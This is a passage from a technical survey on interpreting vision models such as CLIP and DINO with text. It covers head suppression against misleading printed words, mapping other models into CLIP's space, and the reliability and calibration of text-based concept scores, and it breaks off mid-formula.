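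- **Clarity** is the average similarity between the images that most activate a feature. A feature for Siamese cats activates on similar pictures. A feature for writing activates on book covers, product labels and street signs, which have little else in common, so its clarity is low.
- **Text attribution** measures how much a feature depends on the patches that contain writing, using images to which the researchers have added a word at a known position.

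Each head's score is the average of its features' scores. In the selected heads, the class token then attends only to itself, so these heads can't copy anything from the image patches. Because later layers recompute their outputs, the edit also changes the heads' indirect effects.

The researchers tested five CLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The table gives the average accuracy in naming the object. The first column is for ordinary photographs, and the others are for images with misleading words.

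| Heads suppressed | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Low clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| High text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Low clarity, only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on Disentangling, a set of only 171 images of objects with words on sticky notes. The paper reports a loss of up to 1% on ordinary photographs, but this is an average over the models. In ViT-bigG, suppressing the low-clarity heads lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

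The last row of the table shows a version that reduces this loss. The researchers measure how strong each head's output normally is on images without text, and suppress the head only when its output is well above that level. For ViT-bigG, the loss shrank to 0.4 points. They chose the threshold using images with misleading words, so this version needs examples of the problem in advance.

The random control is more informative than the one in the 2023 Waterbirds experiment. For each model, the researchers suppressed 20 random sets of late heads, each as large as the low-clarity set. The average change on ImageNet with added text ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model. Suppressing the low-clarity heads gave gains of 12.8 to 23.3 points, more than the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG. On ordinary photographs, suppressing random sets reduced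 performance more than suppressing the low-clarity heads did, with average losses of 3.9 to 11.6 points.

Clarity scores can be misleading if the images used to compute them contain the same few words. CLIP gives images that share a word similar representations, so a feature that responds to written words appears to have high clarity. When the researchers added words from a set of five to the images, the rank correlation between a head's clarity score and the measured benefit of suppressing that head fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H. Measuring image similarity with DINOv2, which is trained without text, avoided the problem.

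The study doesn't measure how much worse the edited models become at reading text that matters, such as shop signs or medicine labels. The loss could be large, because the selected heads seem to respond to writing in general. In ViT-B, text attribution ranked the heads almost identically for real words and scrambled letters. Someone who wants CLIP to ignore misleading notes but still read signs would need a more selective edit.

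### Removing a word from a SpLiCE list

With SpLiCE, a user can remove a cue by setting a word's weight to zero and rebuilding the embedding from the remaining words. Bhalla and colleagues did this for "glasses" on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. The edit reduced accuracy at detecting glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, a much larger drop than for gender, where accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.96.

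With an accuracy of 0.69, the embedding may still contain information about glasses. If half of the test photographs showed glasses, guessing would score 0.50, so 0.69 would mean that some of the cue had survived. The score for guessing would change with the share of photographs showing glasses. Related words such as "sunglasses" could carry the remaining information, because SpLiCE removes only very close duplicates from its vocabulary.

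A classifier can also fail after an edit because the information has moved to a direction that the classifier doesn't use. A stricter test would be to train a new classifier on the edited embeddings, using equal numbers of faces with and without glasses. If its accuracy on new photographs were well above 0.50, the embeddings would still contain the cue, even though the old classifier could no longer detect it.

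## Describing vision models trained without language

Many widely used vision models have no text encoder. DeiT learned to classify labelled ImageNet photographs, while DINO and DINOv2 learned from images alone. Each model has its own embedding space, so the dot product of a DINO embedding with a CLIP text embedding has no meaning, even if both vectors have the same number of entries.

The architecture can be a second obstacle. Swin restricts attention to small windows of the image and progressively merges neighbouring patches, while MaxViT mixes attention with convolutions. Some models average all their final tokens instead of using a class token. Each design needs its own derivation of the sum, and some designs can't be fully decomposed. In CLIP's convolutional encoders, for example, the ReLU after every residual addition prevents a full decomposition. If two layers output −1 and 3, applying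 ReLU to their sum gives 2, but applying it to each output separately gives 0 and 3, which add up to 3.

### One map for the whole embedding

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, addressed the first obstacle with a single linear map. They ran ImageNet's training images through a vision model $f$ and through CLIP's image encoder, then fitted a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that predict one embedding from the other:

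$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert W^{\top}f(x)+b-M_{\text{image}}(x)\rVert^2$$

Once an image's representation is mapped into CLIP's space, it can be compared with any CLIP text embedding. The map is linear because a more flexible one might change the content of the representation.

Vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% zero-shot accuracy this way on a task with 17 broad classes. Most models also beat CLIP at naming colours, although that test had only one plain patch for each of 11 colours. But most models barely beat random guessing on handwritten digits and house numbers, so the map can't give them every distinction that CLIP's text encoder can represent.

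The map's training objective affects which words work. When Moayeri and colleagues trained the map to classify ImageNet images instead of predicting CLIP's embeddings, accuracy rose by about 5 points on related tasks and fell by about 11 on unrelated ones. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) gives a general reason to be cautious about maps trained only to produce the right output. They can exploit irregularities in a model's decisions, so their success doesn't show that two models work alike.

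### Splitting other architectures automatically

In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) first split the embedding and then map each part to CLIP's space, because a map for the whole embedding can't show what a single head contributes.

Their splitting algorithm, RepDecompose, uses the computation graph, the record of operations that produced the embedding. It starts at the embedding and works backwards:

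1. At a linear operation with one input, such as multiplication by a matrix, split the input and apply the operation to each part.
2. At an addition, split both inputs and keep all the parts.
3. Where a linear operation adds up heads or tokens, keep the terms separate.
4. At a nonlinear operation, stop and treat its output as one part.

Suppose the embedding is $P$ times the average of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and the last layer computed $b$ as $r+m$, where $m$ is an MLP's output. The algorithm works backwards through $P$, the average and the addition to split the embedding into $Pa/2$, $Pr/2$ and $Pm/2$. Inside the MLP, it goes back through the output matrix and stops at the nonlinear function. It handles layer normalization as Gandelsman and colleagues did for CLIP.

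The full list of parts would be very long, so Balasubramanian and colleagues split each model only as far as attention heads and MLPs, and they leave convolutional blocks whole. They also cut the computational graph at each component's input, which leaves only direct effects. For DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, they analyse 65 components from the last layers and combine the contributions of all earlier layers into one extra vector. Swin has 134 such components and MaxViT has 156.

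### One map per component

The next step, CompAlign, learns a separate linear map $f_i$ for each component's contribution $c_i$, so that the mapped contributions add up to roughly CLIP's embedding of the same image:

$$\sum_i f_i(c_i)\approx z_{\text{CLIP}}$$

Separate maps can distort what a component does. Suppose a head's output varies by 1 along "shape" and by 1.5 along "texture". A map that doubles the first direction and leaves the second alone makes the head look like a shape head. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore impose two conditions for any vectors with $\lVert u\rVert\le\lVert v\rVert$:

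- **Within a component:** $\lVert f_i(u)\rVert\le\lVert f_i(v)\rVert$.
- **Across components:** $\lVert f_i(u)\rVert\le\lVert f_j(v)\rVert$.

They prove that these conditions force every map to satisfy $f_i^{\top}f_i=kI$, with the same $k$ for all components. Such a map can rotate or reflect vectors and multiply all lengths by one common factor, but nothing else. The proof has three steps:

1. If $u$ and $v$ are equally long, each is at most as long as the other. By the first condition, their mapped versions are also equally long, so $f_i$ multiplies every length by one factor $c_i$.
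2. Applying the second condition to $u=v$, in both directions, gives $c_i=c_j$. All maps share one factor $c$.
3. Lengths determine dot products, because $\langle u,v\rangle=\tfrac14(\lVert u+v\rVert^2-\lVert u-v\rVert^2)$. Each map therefore multiplies every dot product by $c^2$, which means $f_i^{\top}f_i=c^2I$.

Training encourages this property with a penalty:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i^{\top}f_i-I\rVert_F$$

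The penalty sets $k$ to 1, which is harmless because the cosine doesn't depend on overall scale. But the maps often can't be exactly orthogonal, because CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than those of most models that Moayeri and colleagues studied, and a linear map into a smaller space must send some directions to zero. A map from 768 dimensions to 512 loses at least 256 dimensions.

Both conditions would also allow a rotation that turned "shape" into "texture", because they preserve lengths but not necessarily meanings. Only the first term of the loss connects directions to words, and it compares CLIP with the sum of all the parts rather than with any single part. If two components always carry the same information, the loss can't fully determine which words belong to which component.

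### Most labels still differ

DeiT's classifier has a vector for each ImageNet class, which Balasubramanian and colleagues used to check the labels. They ran TextSpan on these vectors to get ten class names per component without mapping the components to CLIP. They then mapped the components to CLIP's space, ran TextSpan again with CLIP's embeddings of the class names, and counted exact matches.

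| Maps | Share of labels that match | Cosine distance from CLIP's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| One unrestricted map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| One map per component, no orthogonality penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| One map per component, with the penalty | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Even with the best method, more than 80% of the labels differ from those of the model's own classifier. Two random lists of ten classes would share 1%, so the maps preserve some information. For one component, the classifier's list was almost entirely about interiors, including a wardrobe, a bathtub and a dining table. CompAlign's list also included the bathtub and the dining table, but it had a snorkel, a red wolf and a type of mushroom as well.

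Exact matching is a strict test, since it counts "window shade" and "window screen" as different. TextSpan can also return different lists for similar vectors, so the maps may not cause all of the disagreement. But the labels would often mislead a user who reads them literally.

Using separate maps accounts for most of the gain over the single map and almost doubles the match rate by itself. The orthogonality penalty adds only 0.03. The comparison also leaves out a near-orthogonal single map, which would come as close to meeting both conditions with far fewer weights to fit.

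### Scoring how much a component carries a feature

Instead of giving each component a fixed label, Balasubramanian and colleagues score every pair of component and feature. They describe a feature with a few texts. For location, these are "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh". They embed the texts with CLIP and turn the embeddings into directions $b_1,\dots,b_k$ at right angles to each other. The score is

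$$s_i=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{corr}\big(\langle b_j,f_i(c_i)\rangle,\;\langle b_j,\textstyle\sum_m f_m(c_m)\rangle\big)$$

where the correlation runs over images. A component scores high if its part of the feature rises and falls with the whole embedding's.

The score doesn't measure how large a component's contribution is. If the embedding's values along one direction are 1, 2 and 3 for three images, a component that contributes 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 has a correlation of 1. A high score is therefore a reason to test whether the model depends on a component, but doesn't prove this dependence.

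To validate the scores, they built a proxy from CLIP. For each text, they computed its similarity to a component's mapped output and to CLIP's own image embedding, then correlated the two similarities across images. They compared the rankings from the scores and the proxy using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Model | Ranking features for a component | Ranking components for a feature |
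|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.531 | 0.684 |
| DINO | 0.714 | 0.723 |
| DINOv2 | 0.716 | 0.703 |
| Swin | 0.628 | 0.801 |
| MaxViT | 0.681 | 0.849 |

Agreement was highest for animals and locations, and lowest for shape in DINOv2, at 0.51. But the proxy isn't independent of the score, because both use the same maps and text embeddings, and training had already pushed the mapped total towards CLIP's embedding. The correlations show that the score is consistent with how the mapped components relate to CLIP's text embeddings, but the score and the proxy could share the same errors.

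The scores suggest that features are spread over many components. When the researchers searched for "forest" and "beach" using groups of three DeiT components, many different groups returned suitable images. In Swin and MaxViT, single components didn't respond strongly to any feature, but several together could represent one.

Ablation also suggests the same redundancy. Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the direct effects of more and more layers with their averages, starting from the last layer. CLIP and DINOv2, which weren't trained on ImageNet, soon lost all their ImageNet accuracy. Models trained on ImageNet lost accuracy gradually and reached zero only after more than half of their layers had been replaced. MaxViT's accuracy hardly changed when its last four layers were replaced.

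### Removing backgrounds and outlining objects

Balasubramanian and colleagues used the scores to edit models for the Waterbirds test. In each model, they mean-ablated the ten components that scored high for location but not for birds. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after.

| Model | Worst group | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 98.5 → 97.1 | 99.1 → 98.0 |
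| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 98.5 → 94.4 | 98.2 → 95.6 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 98.9 → 98.9 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 95.9 → 94.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 |

Accuracy on the worst group rose in all five models. Accuracy mostly fell slightly where the background matched the bird, as expected after removing a cue that helps there. DINOv2 had little room to improve. Ten components are a much smaller share of Swin or MaxViT than of DINO, which may explain why Swin and MaxViT gained less. The researchers don't report what happens after removing ten random components, so it is uncertain how much of the gain depends on the scores.

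Mapped patch contributions can also outline objects. On ImageNet classes, they reached a pixel accuracy of 77.2% for DeiT and 75.8% for DINO, while the older method by Chefer and colleagues reached 73.1% for both models. Unlike the Waterbirds edit, this test uses the mapped vectors directly, so it gives some evidence that the maps preserve where an object is.

### Whether the words describe the model or the map

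A map trained to imitate CLIP may introduce distinctions that CLIP makes but the vision model does not. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) found that DINOv2 grouped pictures of dogs mainly by breed, while CLIP grouped animals by gesture. When photographs had words printed on them, CLIP grouped the photographs by those words, while DINOv2 grouped them by visual content.

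Suppose a model represents huskies but not snow, and most huskies in the images used to fit the map stand in snow. The map can lower its error by turning "husky" partly into "snow". A component that detects huskies would then get the label "snow" because of an association in those images.

Balasubramanian and colleagues address this concern by searching for images in the model's own space. They pick the components whose score for one feature most exceeds their scores for all other features, add up those components' original contributions $c_i$, and compare images by the cosine between these sums. For a handbag with a leopard print, searching with the "pattern" components returned leopards, while searching with the "fabric" components returned other bags of similar glossy material.

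This comparison doesn't use the maps, so they can't have created the similarity between the handbag and the leopards. The components respond to different properties, but the maps helped choose them, and the researchers adjusted the number of components for each reference image. The evidence consists of examples, with no count of successes. It supports broad roles such as "pattern" better than the exact words that TextSpan assigns.

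Even an accurate word may describe a feature that the model detects but doesn't use for its prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives the example of a picture that a classifier labels "cat", but for which the single map returns "cushions". The paper's method, TEXTER, finds the few units that contribute most to the prediction, generates an image that strongly activates them, and maps that image to CLIP's space. For the cat picture, it returns "whisker spots".

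For a small DINO transformer, random texts had an average CLIP similarity of 0.218 to these generated images, compared with 0.222 for explanations from the single map and 0.233 for those from TEXTER. The comparison favours TEXTER because it uses TEXTER's own images as the standard. For transformers, TEXTER also needs a sparse autoencoder. The DINO model assigned 89% of the generated images to the class they should explain when TEXTER used one, but only 8% when it didn't.

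*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* tests the words by erasing concepts from an image's representation and checking whether this changes the prediction from the classifier's own final layer. To do this, it learns linear maps from two convolutional classifiers to CLIP's space and back. For some pictures of ships, keeping only "harbour" preserved the prediction, while for others, both "bay" and "countryside" had to be erased to change it. This connects the words to the model's decisions, although erasing one concept can also alter others.

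### Bringing text to DINO models

Most recent work on DINO and language instead brings text into the vision model's space. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) keeps DINOv2 frozen and trains a text encoder to match its images to captions. *DINOv3* (2025) uses the same strategy. It joins the class token to the average of the patch tokens before comparing the result with text, so that the text also matches local content.

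This approach avoids CLIP's image encoder, but it doesn't provide text directions inside the original model. According to *dinov3.seg* (2026), which builds a segmentation method on the DINOv3 version, the approach adds small transformer blocks to connect images and text. These blocks are nonlinear, so a text direction in their output doesn't correspond to a fixed direction in the frozen model's output.

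Barsellotti, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Talking to DINO*, instead send CLIP's text embeddings into DINOv2's patch space through a small learned network:

$$\psi(t)=W_b^{\top}\tanh(W_a^{\top}t+b_a)+b_b$$

During training, each DINOv2 head's attention map gives a weighted average of the patches, and the loss uses the average that best matches the caption. A purely linear map did nearly as well, with an mIoU of 85.1% instead of 87.1% on Pascal VOC, a segmentation benchmark with 20 classes here. Simple text directions therefore fit DINOv2's patches well, but the same recipe failed with other models of the same size:

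| Vision model | Pascal VOC, 20 classes | PASCAL Context, 59 classes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.1% | 39.8% |
| CLIP | 55.4% | 14.9% |
| DINO | 27.3% | 11.2% |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden patches | 9.5% | 4.3% |

A model that scores low here may still have the concepts. CLIP also does badly, although its image embeddings are designed to match text. The test depends on clean patch vectors and attention maps, which Barsellotti and colleagues consider DINOv2's particular strength.

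*DINOde* (Yoon, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single projection with a continuous path that moves CLIP's text embeddings into DINOv3's space. Like most of this work, it aims to improve segmentation. A more flexible map is a drawback for explanation, because more of the match between words and images may come from the map itself.

### Words without a map

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, found a way to get word directions without any map or text encoder. They print a word $w$ on 96 background photographs and run the vision model on each. From each result they subtract the model's output for a control image, in which a scrambled texture replaces the letters:

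$$\hat\tau_w=\frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\big[f(x_s\oplus w)-f(x_s\oplus\tilde w_s)\big]$$

Subtracting the average over all words gives the word's direction. They then compared the directions for 200 class names with the average embeddings of photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes, which were also centred.

| Model | Correct class among the ten most similar |
|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B | 85.5% |
| DINOv3-H | 64.5% |
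| DINOv3-7B | 32.5% |
| DINOv3-L | 12.0% |
| DINOv2-G | 0.5% |
| Chance | 1.0% |

DINOv3-H ranked the correct class first for over half of the names, although it had never trained on captions. The match was almost as close when the researchers used only photographs without detected text, so writing in the photographs doesn't explain the result. The researchers can't explain why DINOv3-H does better than DINOv3-7B, the larger model it learned from.

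These directions lie in the model's own output space, so a researcher could use them as TextSpan's description pool for DINOv3-H and avoid the problem of CLIP's distinctions. But the method fails for DINOv2 and the smallest DINOv3 model tested, and the directions reflect spelling as well as meaning. In DINOv3-7B, the word closest to "petrol" is "patrol", just ahead of "gasoline". A head that responds to printed letters could therefore get a label that matches the spelling of the printed text but not its meaning.

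## Checking that a text score measures the concept it names

Nearly all the methods so far measure a concept by taking a dot product with a text embedding, such as that of "striped" for stripes. For this to work, images with stripes have to score higher than images without them. The score also has to depend on the stripes rather than on zebras or the grassland behind them. If a user interprets the difference between 0.20 and 0.25, the size of the score has to be meaningful too.

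Most tests of these assumptions use the whole image embedding, so a head's label needs its own test even if the same word works well for the whole embedding.

### Ranking images with and without the concept

The usual measure of ranking is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

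Much of the evidence comes from concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first score an image for named concepts, such as "red wing", and then predict the class from those scores alone. Many take the scores from CLIP, so researchers can compare them with human labels. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on four datasets in *Concepts Worth Having*. They also trained a classifier to predict the concepts from the image embeddings, using 340 human-labelled images and no text embeddings. The table gives the average AUC over concepts.

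| Dataset | CLIP text scores | Trained on CLIP embeddings | Trained on DINOv3 embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d (rendered objects) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Derma (skin lesions) | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The text scores are better than guessing, but an AUC of 0.66 means they put about a third of the pairs in the wrong order. The second column shows that CLIP's image embeddings contain much more information about these concepts than the text scores capture. Part of the gap may come from the trained classifier being more flexible than a dot product with a single direction.

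CLIP's text scores seem to measure objects better than their properties. Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022), in *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, used photographs labelled with an object and its state, such as "ripe apple". They trained a linear classifier to predict these pairs from CLIP's scores for the separate words. The classifier's largest weights belonged to the right words for 68.5% of the objects but only 34.3% of the states. For a classifier trained on the true labels, both figures were above 99%.

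### Separating a concept from its surroundings

A text score can rank images well without detecting the concept it names. If most pictures with a beak show birds, a score that only detects birds will have a high AUC for "beak". *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) controls for this by comparing images of the same class with and without a given part. It also scores images of a second class that never has the part.

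| Dataset | Same class, part present | Same class, part absent | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

The average score was nearly the same whether or not the part was present, but it was clearly lower for images of the other class. In 40% to 50% of the comparisons within a class, the images without the part had the higher average, and chance would give 50%. The test covers only parts of objects, and a small part may change the embedding very little. But the result suggests that much of the AUC for a word such as "beak" could come from recognizing the kind of object.

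*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group as *Concepts Worth Having*, found another sign of this problem. Its task on Shapes3d was to detect a red pill-shaped object. The researchers trained classifiers on the concepts least related to the answer, then gradually added the others. Classifiers trained on CLIP's scores did far better than the true values of the same concepts would allow. This excess, called leakage, was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for a model trained on human concept labels. CLIP's scores for the least related concepts must therefore contain information about the object. On CelebA, leakage was about equal for the two kinds of model (0.42 and 0.41).

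Leakage helps explain how a classifier can be accurate even if its concepts are wrong. When Yun and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's scores for bird attributes, it identified the species in 52.6% of images. When they gave the same classifier the true attributes, its accuracy fell to 8.0%, while a classifier trained on the true attributes reached 98.0%. Some of the drop may come from the change of scale, since the true attributes are all 0 or 1 and CLIP's scores are not. Examining the first classifier's weights avoids this problem, and only 37.6% of the largest weights belonged to attributes that the species has, compared with 96.5% for the classifier trained on the true attributes.

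The size of the body part doesn't explain these errors. The weights were right more often for the colour of the nape (56.4%) than for the colour of the wings (41.7%), although wings are larger.

### Concept association bias

A description that combines an object and a property can score highly even when the property belongs to another object in the image. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, gave CLIP pictures of fruit and vegetables on a white background and had it choose among five colours to complete a sentence such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is [mask]". With one object, CLIP chose the right colour 92.9% of the time. With two, it was right only 1.1% of the time and chose the other object's colour 93.2% of the time, such as purple for a lemon beside an eggplant.

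They call this concept association bias, and they attribute it to CLIP treating both the picture and the sentence as unordered collections of concepts. "Lemon" already implies yellow, so "yellow" adds little to the sentence, whereas "purple" partly describes the eggplant.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose "lemon", "yellow", "eggplant" and "purple" all have vectors of length one. The dot product is 0.5 between "lemon" and "yellow" and between "eggplant" and "purple", and zero for all other pairs. The image embedding is the sum of all four vectors, and each text embedding is the sum of the vectors for its two words.

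| Text | Dot product with the image | Length of the text vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow lemon | 3 | 1.73 | 0.71 |
| purple lemon | 3 | 1.41 | 0.87 |

Both texts have the same dot product with the image. "Purple lemon" has the higher cosine because its two words overlap less, which makes its vector shorter.

If a picture showed a red lemon and a green eggplant, neither colour would be associated with either object, so "red lemon" and "green lemon" would get the same score. Yamada and colleagues found nearly this result when they tested CLIP on generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours. CLIP chose the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time.

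The bias also appears in ordinary photographs. Yamada and colleagues looked at 100 of CLIP's mistakes on colour questions from a standard benchmark and attributed about half to this bias. A label such as "purple lemon" may therefore fit a head that responds to lemons and eggplants, even if the head never responds to a purple lemon.

Adding a false detail to a description can raise its CLIP score. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) added one plausible but false detail to each of a set of short, correct descriptions of photographs. CLIP scored the correct description higher in only 34.0% of cases, and in 27.8% when the false detail was a relation between objects, whereas guessing would give 50%. This matters for TextSpan because its description pool consists of sentences, and a sentence can score highly even if only part of it is true.

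### Random words as descriptions

Some classification methods add descriptions to the class names. One asks GPT-3 for visual features of each class, then averages the image's similarity to texts such as "waffle, which has a round shape". This raises accuracy. To test whether the gain comes from CLIP detecting the features described, *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with random words or characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m". The table gives zero-shot accuracy for ViT-B/32 in percent.

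| Text added to the class name | Average of eight datasets | Textures only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.34 | 43.18 |
| GPT-3's features for the class | 58.56 | 43.99 |
| One random selection of GPT-3's features, used for every class | 58.16 | 43.35 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 | 43.16 |

On average, the random text helped as much as the real features. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over many wordings, which gives a more reliable embedding for the class. When they used only the best-matching feature instead of the average, accuracy fell.

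The meaning of the features may still help a little in some cases. On textures, only GPT-3's features for the class clearly improved accuracy, by 0.8 points. They also beat random text by 0.2 points on average with ViT-L/14 and by 0.6 with a ResNet-50. But if adding "round shape" improves accuracy, that is weak evidence that the text's score measures roundness.

### What the size of a score means

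An image can score 0.25 for "striped" and 0.22 for "spotted" without having more stripes than spots. Centring removes the part of each score that comes from the average image, but the spread of scores can still differ between texts.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP's space. Adding "not" to a word doesn't produce an opposite direction either. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a word and its negation are more similar, on average, than a photograph and its own caption.

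One reply to these problems is to compare scores only within one set of images. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a concept bottleneck method, rescales each concept's scores using the lowest and highest values in the training set:

$$z_j=\frac{s_j-\min s_j}{\max s_j-\min s_j}$$

This scales each concept's scores from 0 to 1, but a 1 only marks the highest-scoring image for that concept. Even if the training set contained no stripes, some image would get a 1 for "striped".

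With labelled images, a user can calibrate scores better by fitting a curve such as $p=1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$, which turns a score $s$ into the probability that the concept is present. About 80% of the images given a probability of 0.8 should then have the concept. Raw CLIP scores are poorly calibrated. In 2026, Debole and colleagues measured calibration errors of 0.77 to 0.89 for them, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for the classifier trained on CLIP embeddings and 340 labelled images.

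Rescaling and calibration curves can't fix a bad ranking because, as long as $a$ is positive, both keep the images in the same order and leave the AUC unchanged. The classifier that Debole and colleagues trained improves both calibration and ranking because it uses the whole embedding instead of adjusting the text score.

Comparing groups of similar images can work even without calibration. SpLiCE's weights have no meaningful unit, but they could still track yellow cars and convertibles over the years, because an error that affects every year equally doesn't change the trend. But if photographers had taken more of their car pictures on beaches over time, the weight for "convertible" might have risen without any change in the cars.

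### Why the scores go wrong

Captions leave out most of what an image shows. For example, the caption "a dog in the park" omits the dog's colour, its collar and the weather. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) calls this an information imbalance. The image encoder processes the image without access to the caption, so it does best by representing the details that captions usually include, which are mostly objects.

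To test this idea, Schrodi and colleagues trained models on pictures of digits that varied in properties such as colour and thickness. They used the same pictures throughout but changed how many of these properties the captions mentioned. They conclude that the imbalance between what pictures show and what captions mention causes both the bias towards objects and the modality gap. The bias depends on how often captions mention something when it is present, not on how often the word appears overall.

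Co-occurrence adds to the problem because the contrastive loss only requires the true caption to score higher than the other captions in the batch. If most photographs with "leash" in the caption show a dog in a park, detecting dogs and parks may be enough, so training may do little to make the model detect the leash itself. Kargi and colleagues similarly attribute the half-truth errors to training that matches whole captions without checking their parts.

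The modality gap includes a difference in how image and text embeddings are arranged, as well as a shift between them. Schrodi and colleagues averaged each class's image and text embeddings separately, then compared the order of each class's neighbours in the two sets. On their scale, 0 means the same order, 1 the reverse order and 0.5 no relation. CLIP scored 0.34 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but about 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and three sets of 100 ImageNet classes. Centring can't correct this kind of mismatch. However, the measure counts distant classes as much as close ones, so the nearest neighbours may still agree.

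Captions also rarely mention what is absent, which gives CLIP few examples of negation. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) examined a model for chest X-rays and found that the negation word accounted for only 0.107 of the prompt's influence on the score. Training with opposite descriptions raised this share to 0.127. These shares are limited evidence, since a word can change a sentence's meaning without having a large share of the influence.

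### Newer encoders

SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, replaces the contrastive loss with one that classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. Its output is closer to a probability than CLIP's, but for the text "striped" it is the probability that the text belongs with the image, not that the image contains stripes. The two differ because a photograph of a striped cat rarely has the caption "striped".

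The evidence doesn't suggest that SigLIP fixes these problems. It scored about 0.50 on every dataset, including CIFAR-10, in Schrodi and colleagues' comparison of neighbours. In *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), a SigLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 66.8% on captions with replaced or swapped attributes. *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) found that CLIP's scores passed a test for mismatches between text and 360-degree images, but SigLIP's failed it. None of these results shows whether the scores of SigLIP 2, a newer model, separate a property from its context, and the tests with matched images and pairs of fruit didn't include it.

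Training on the parts of captions reduces some errors. Kargi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to score each correct part of a caption, such as "brown horse", above a slightly altered version, such as "white horse". The model then scored the correct description above the half-truth in 76.4% of cases, and still did so in 67.2% when a different language model wrote the false details. However, the fine-tuned CLIP is a new model, as Sparse CLIP is.

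The type of model may matter more than its age. OFA, which learns only by generating text, named the right colour 85.5% of the time in the test with two fruits. But such a model doesn't produce a text direction to compare with an image embedding.

### Does a biased score still describe CLIP?

A defender of these methods could reply that they are meant to explain CLIP, not what an image actually shows. If CLIP's embedding of "leash" is close to its embeddings of park pictures, a high "leash" score for an empty park accurately reflects how CLIP represents the word. Someone who uses CLIP to search for "leash" will get the park, so the score predicts CLIP's behaviour.

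This reply works well when CLIP's output depends on the same text, but it is weaker for labels on heads or directions. When CLIP classifies a zebra, it compares the image with the embedding of "zebra" and may not use the embedding of "striped" at all. Someone who sees a head labeled "striped" will also expect it to respond to striped shirts, and may remove it to make CLIP ignore stripes. If the head instead responds to African wildlife, removing it will have a different effect.

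The reply doesn't help with auditing a dataset either, because the auditor wants to know what the images contain.

### A check with matched images

A user can test a label with a few hundred images:

1. Write down the exact text and the things that usually accompany the concept.
2. For each context, collect images with and without the concept, such as striped and plain cats on sofas, and striped and plain shirts on hangers. Have people label them without seeing the scores.
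3. Score every image with the text. To test a head's label, use the head's contribution instead of the whole embedding.
4. Compare images only within the same context, and count how often the image with the concept scores higher.

With $n_g$ images that have the concept and $m_g$ that don't in context $g$, the matched AUC is

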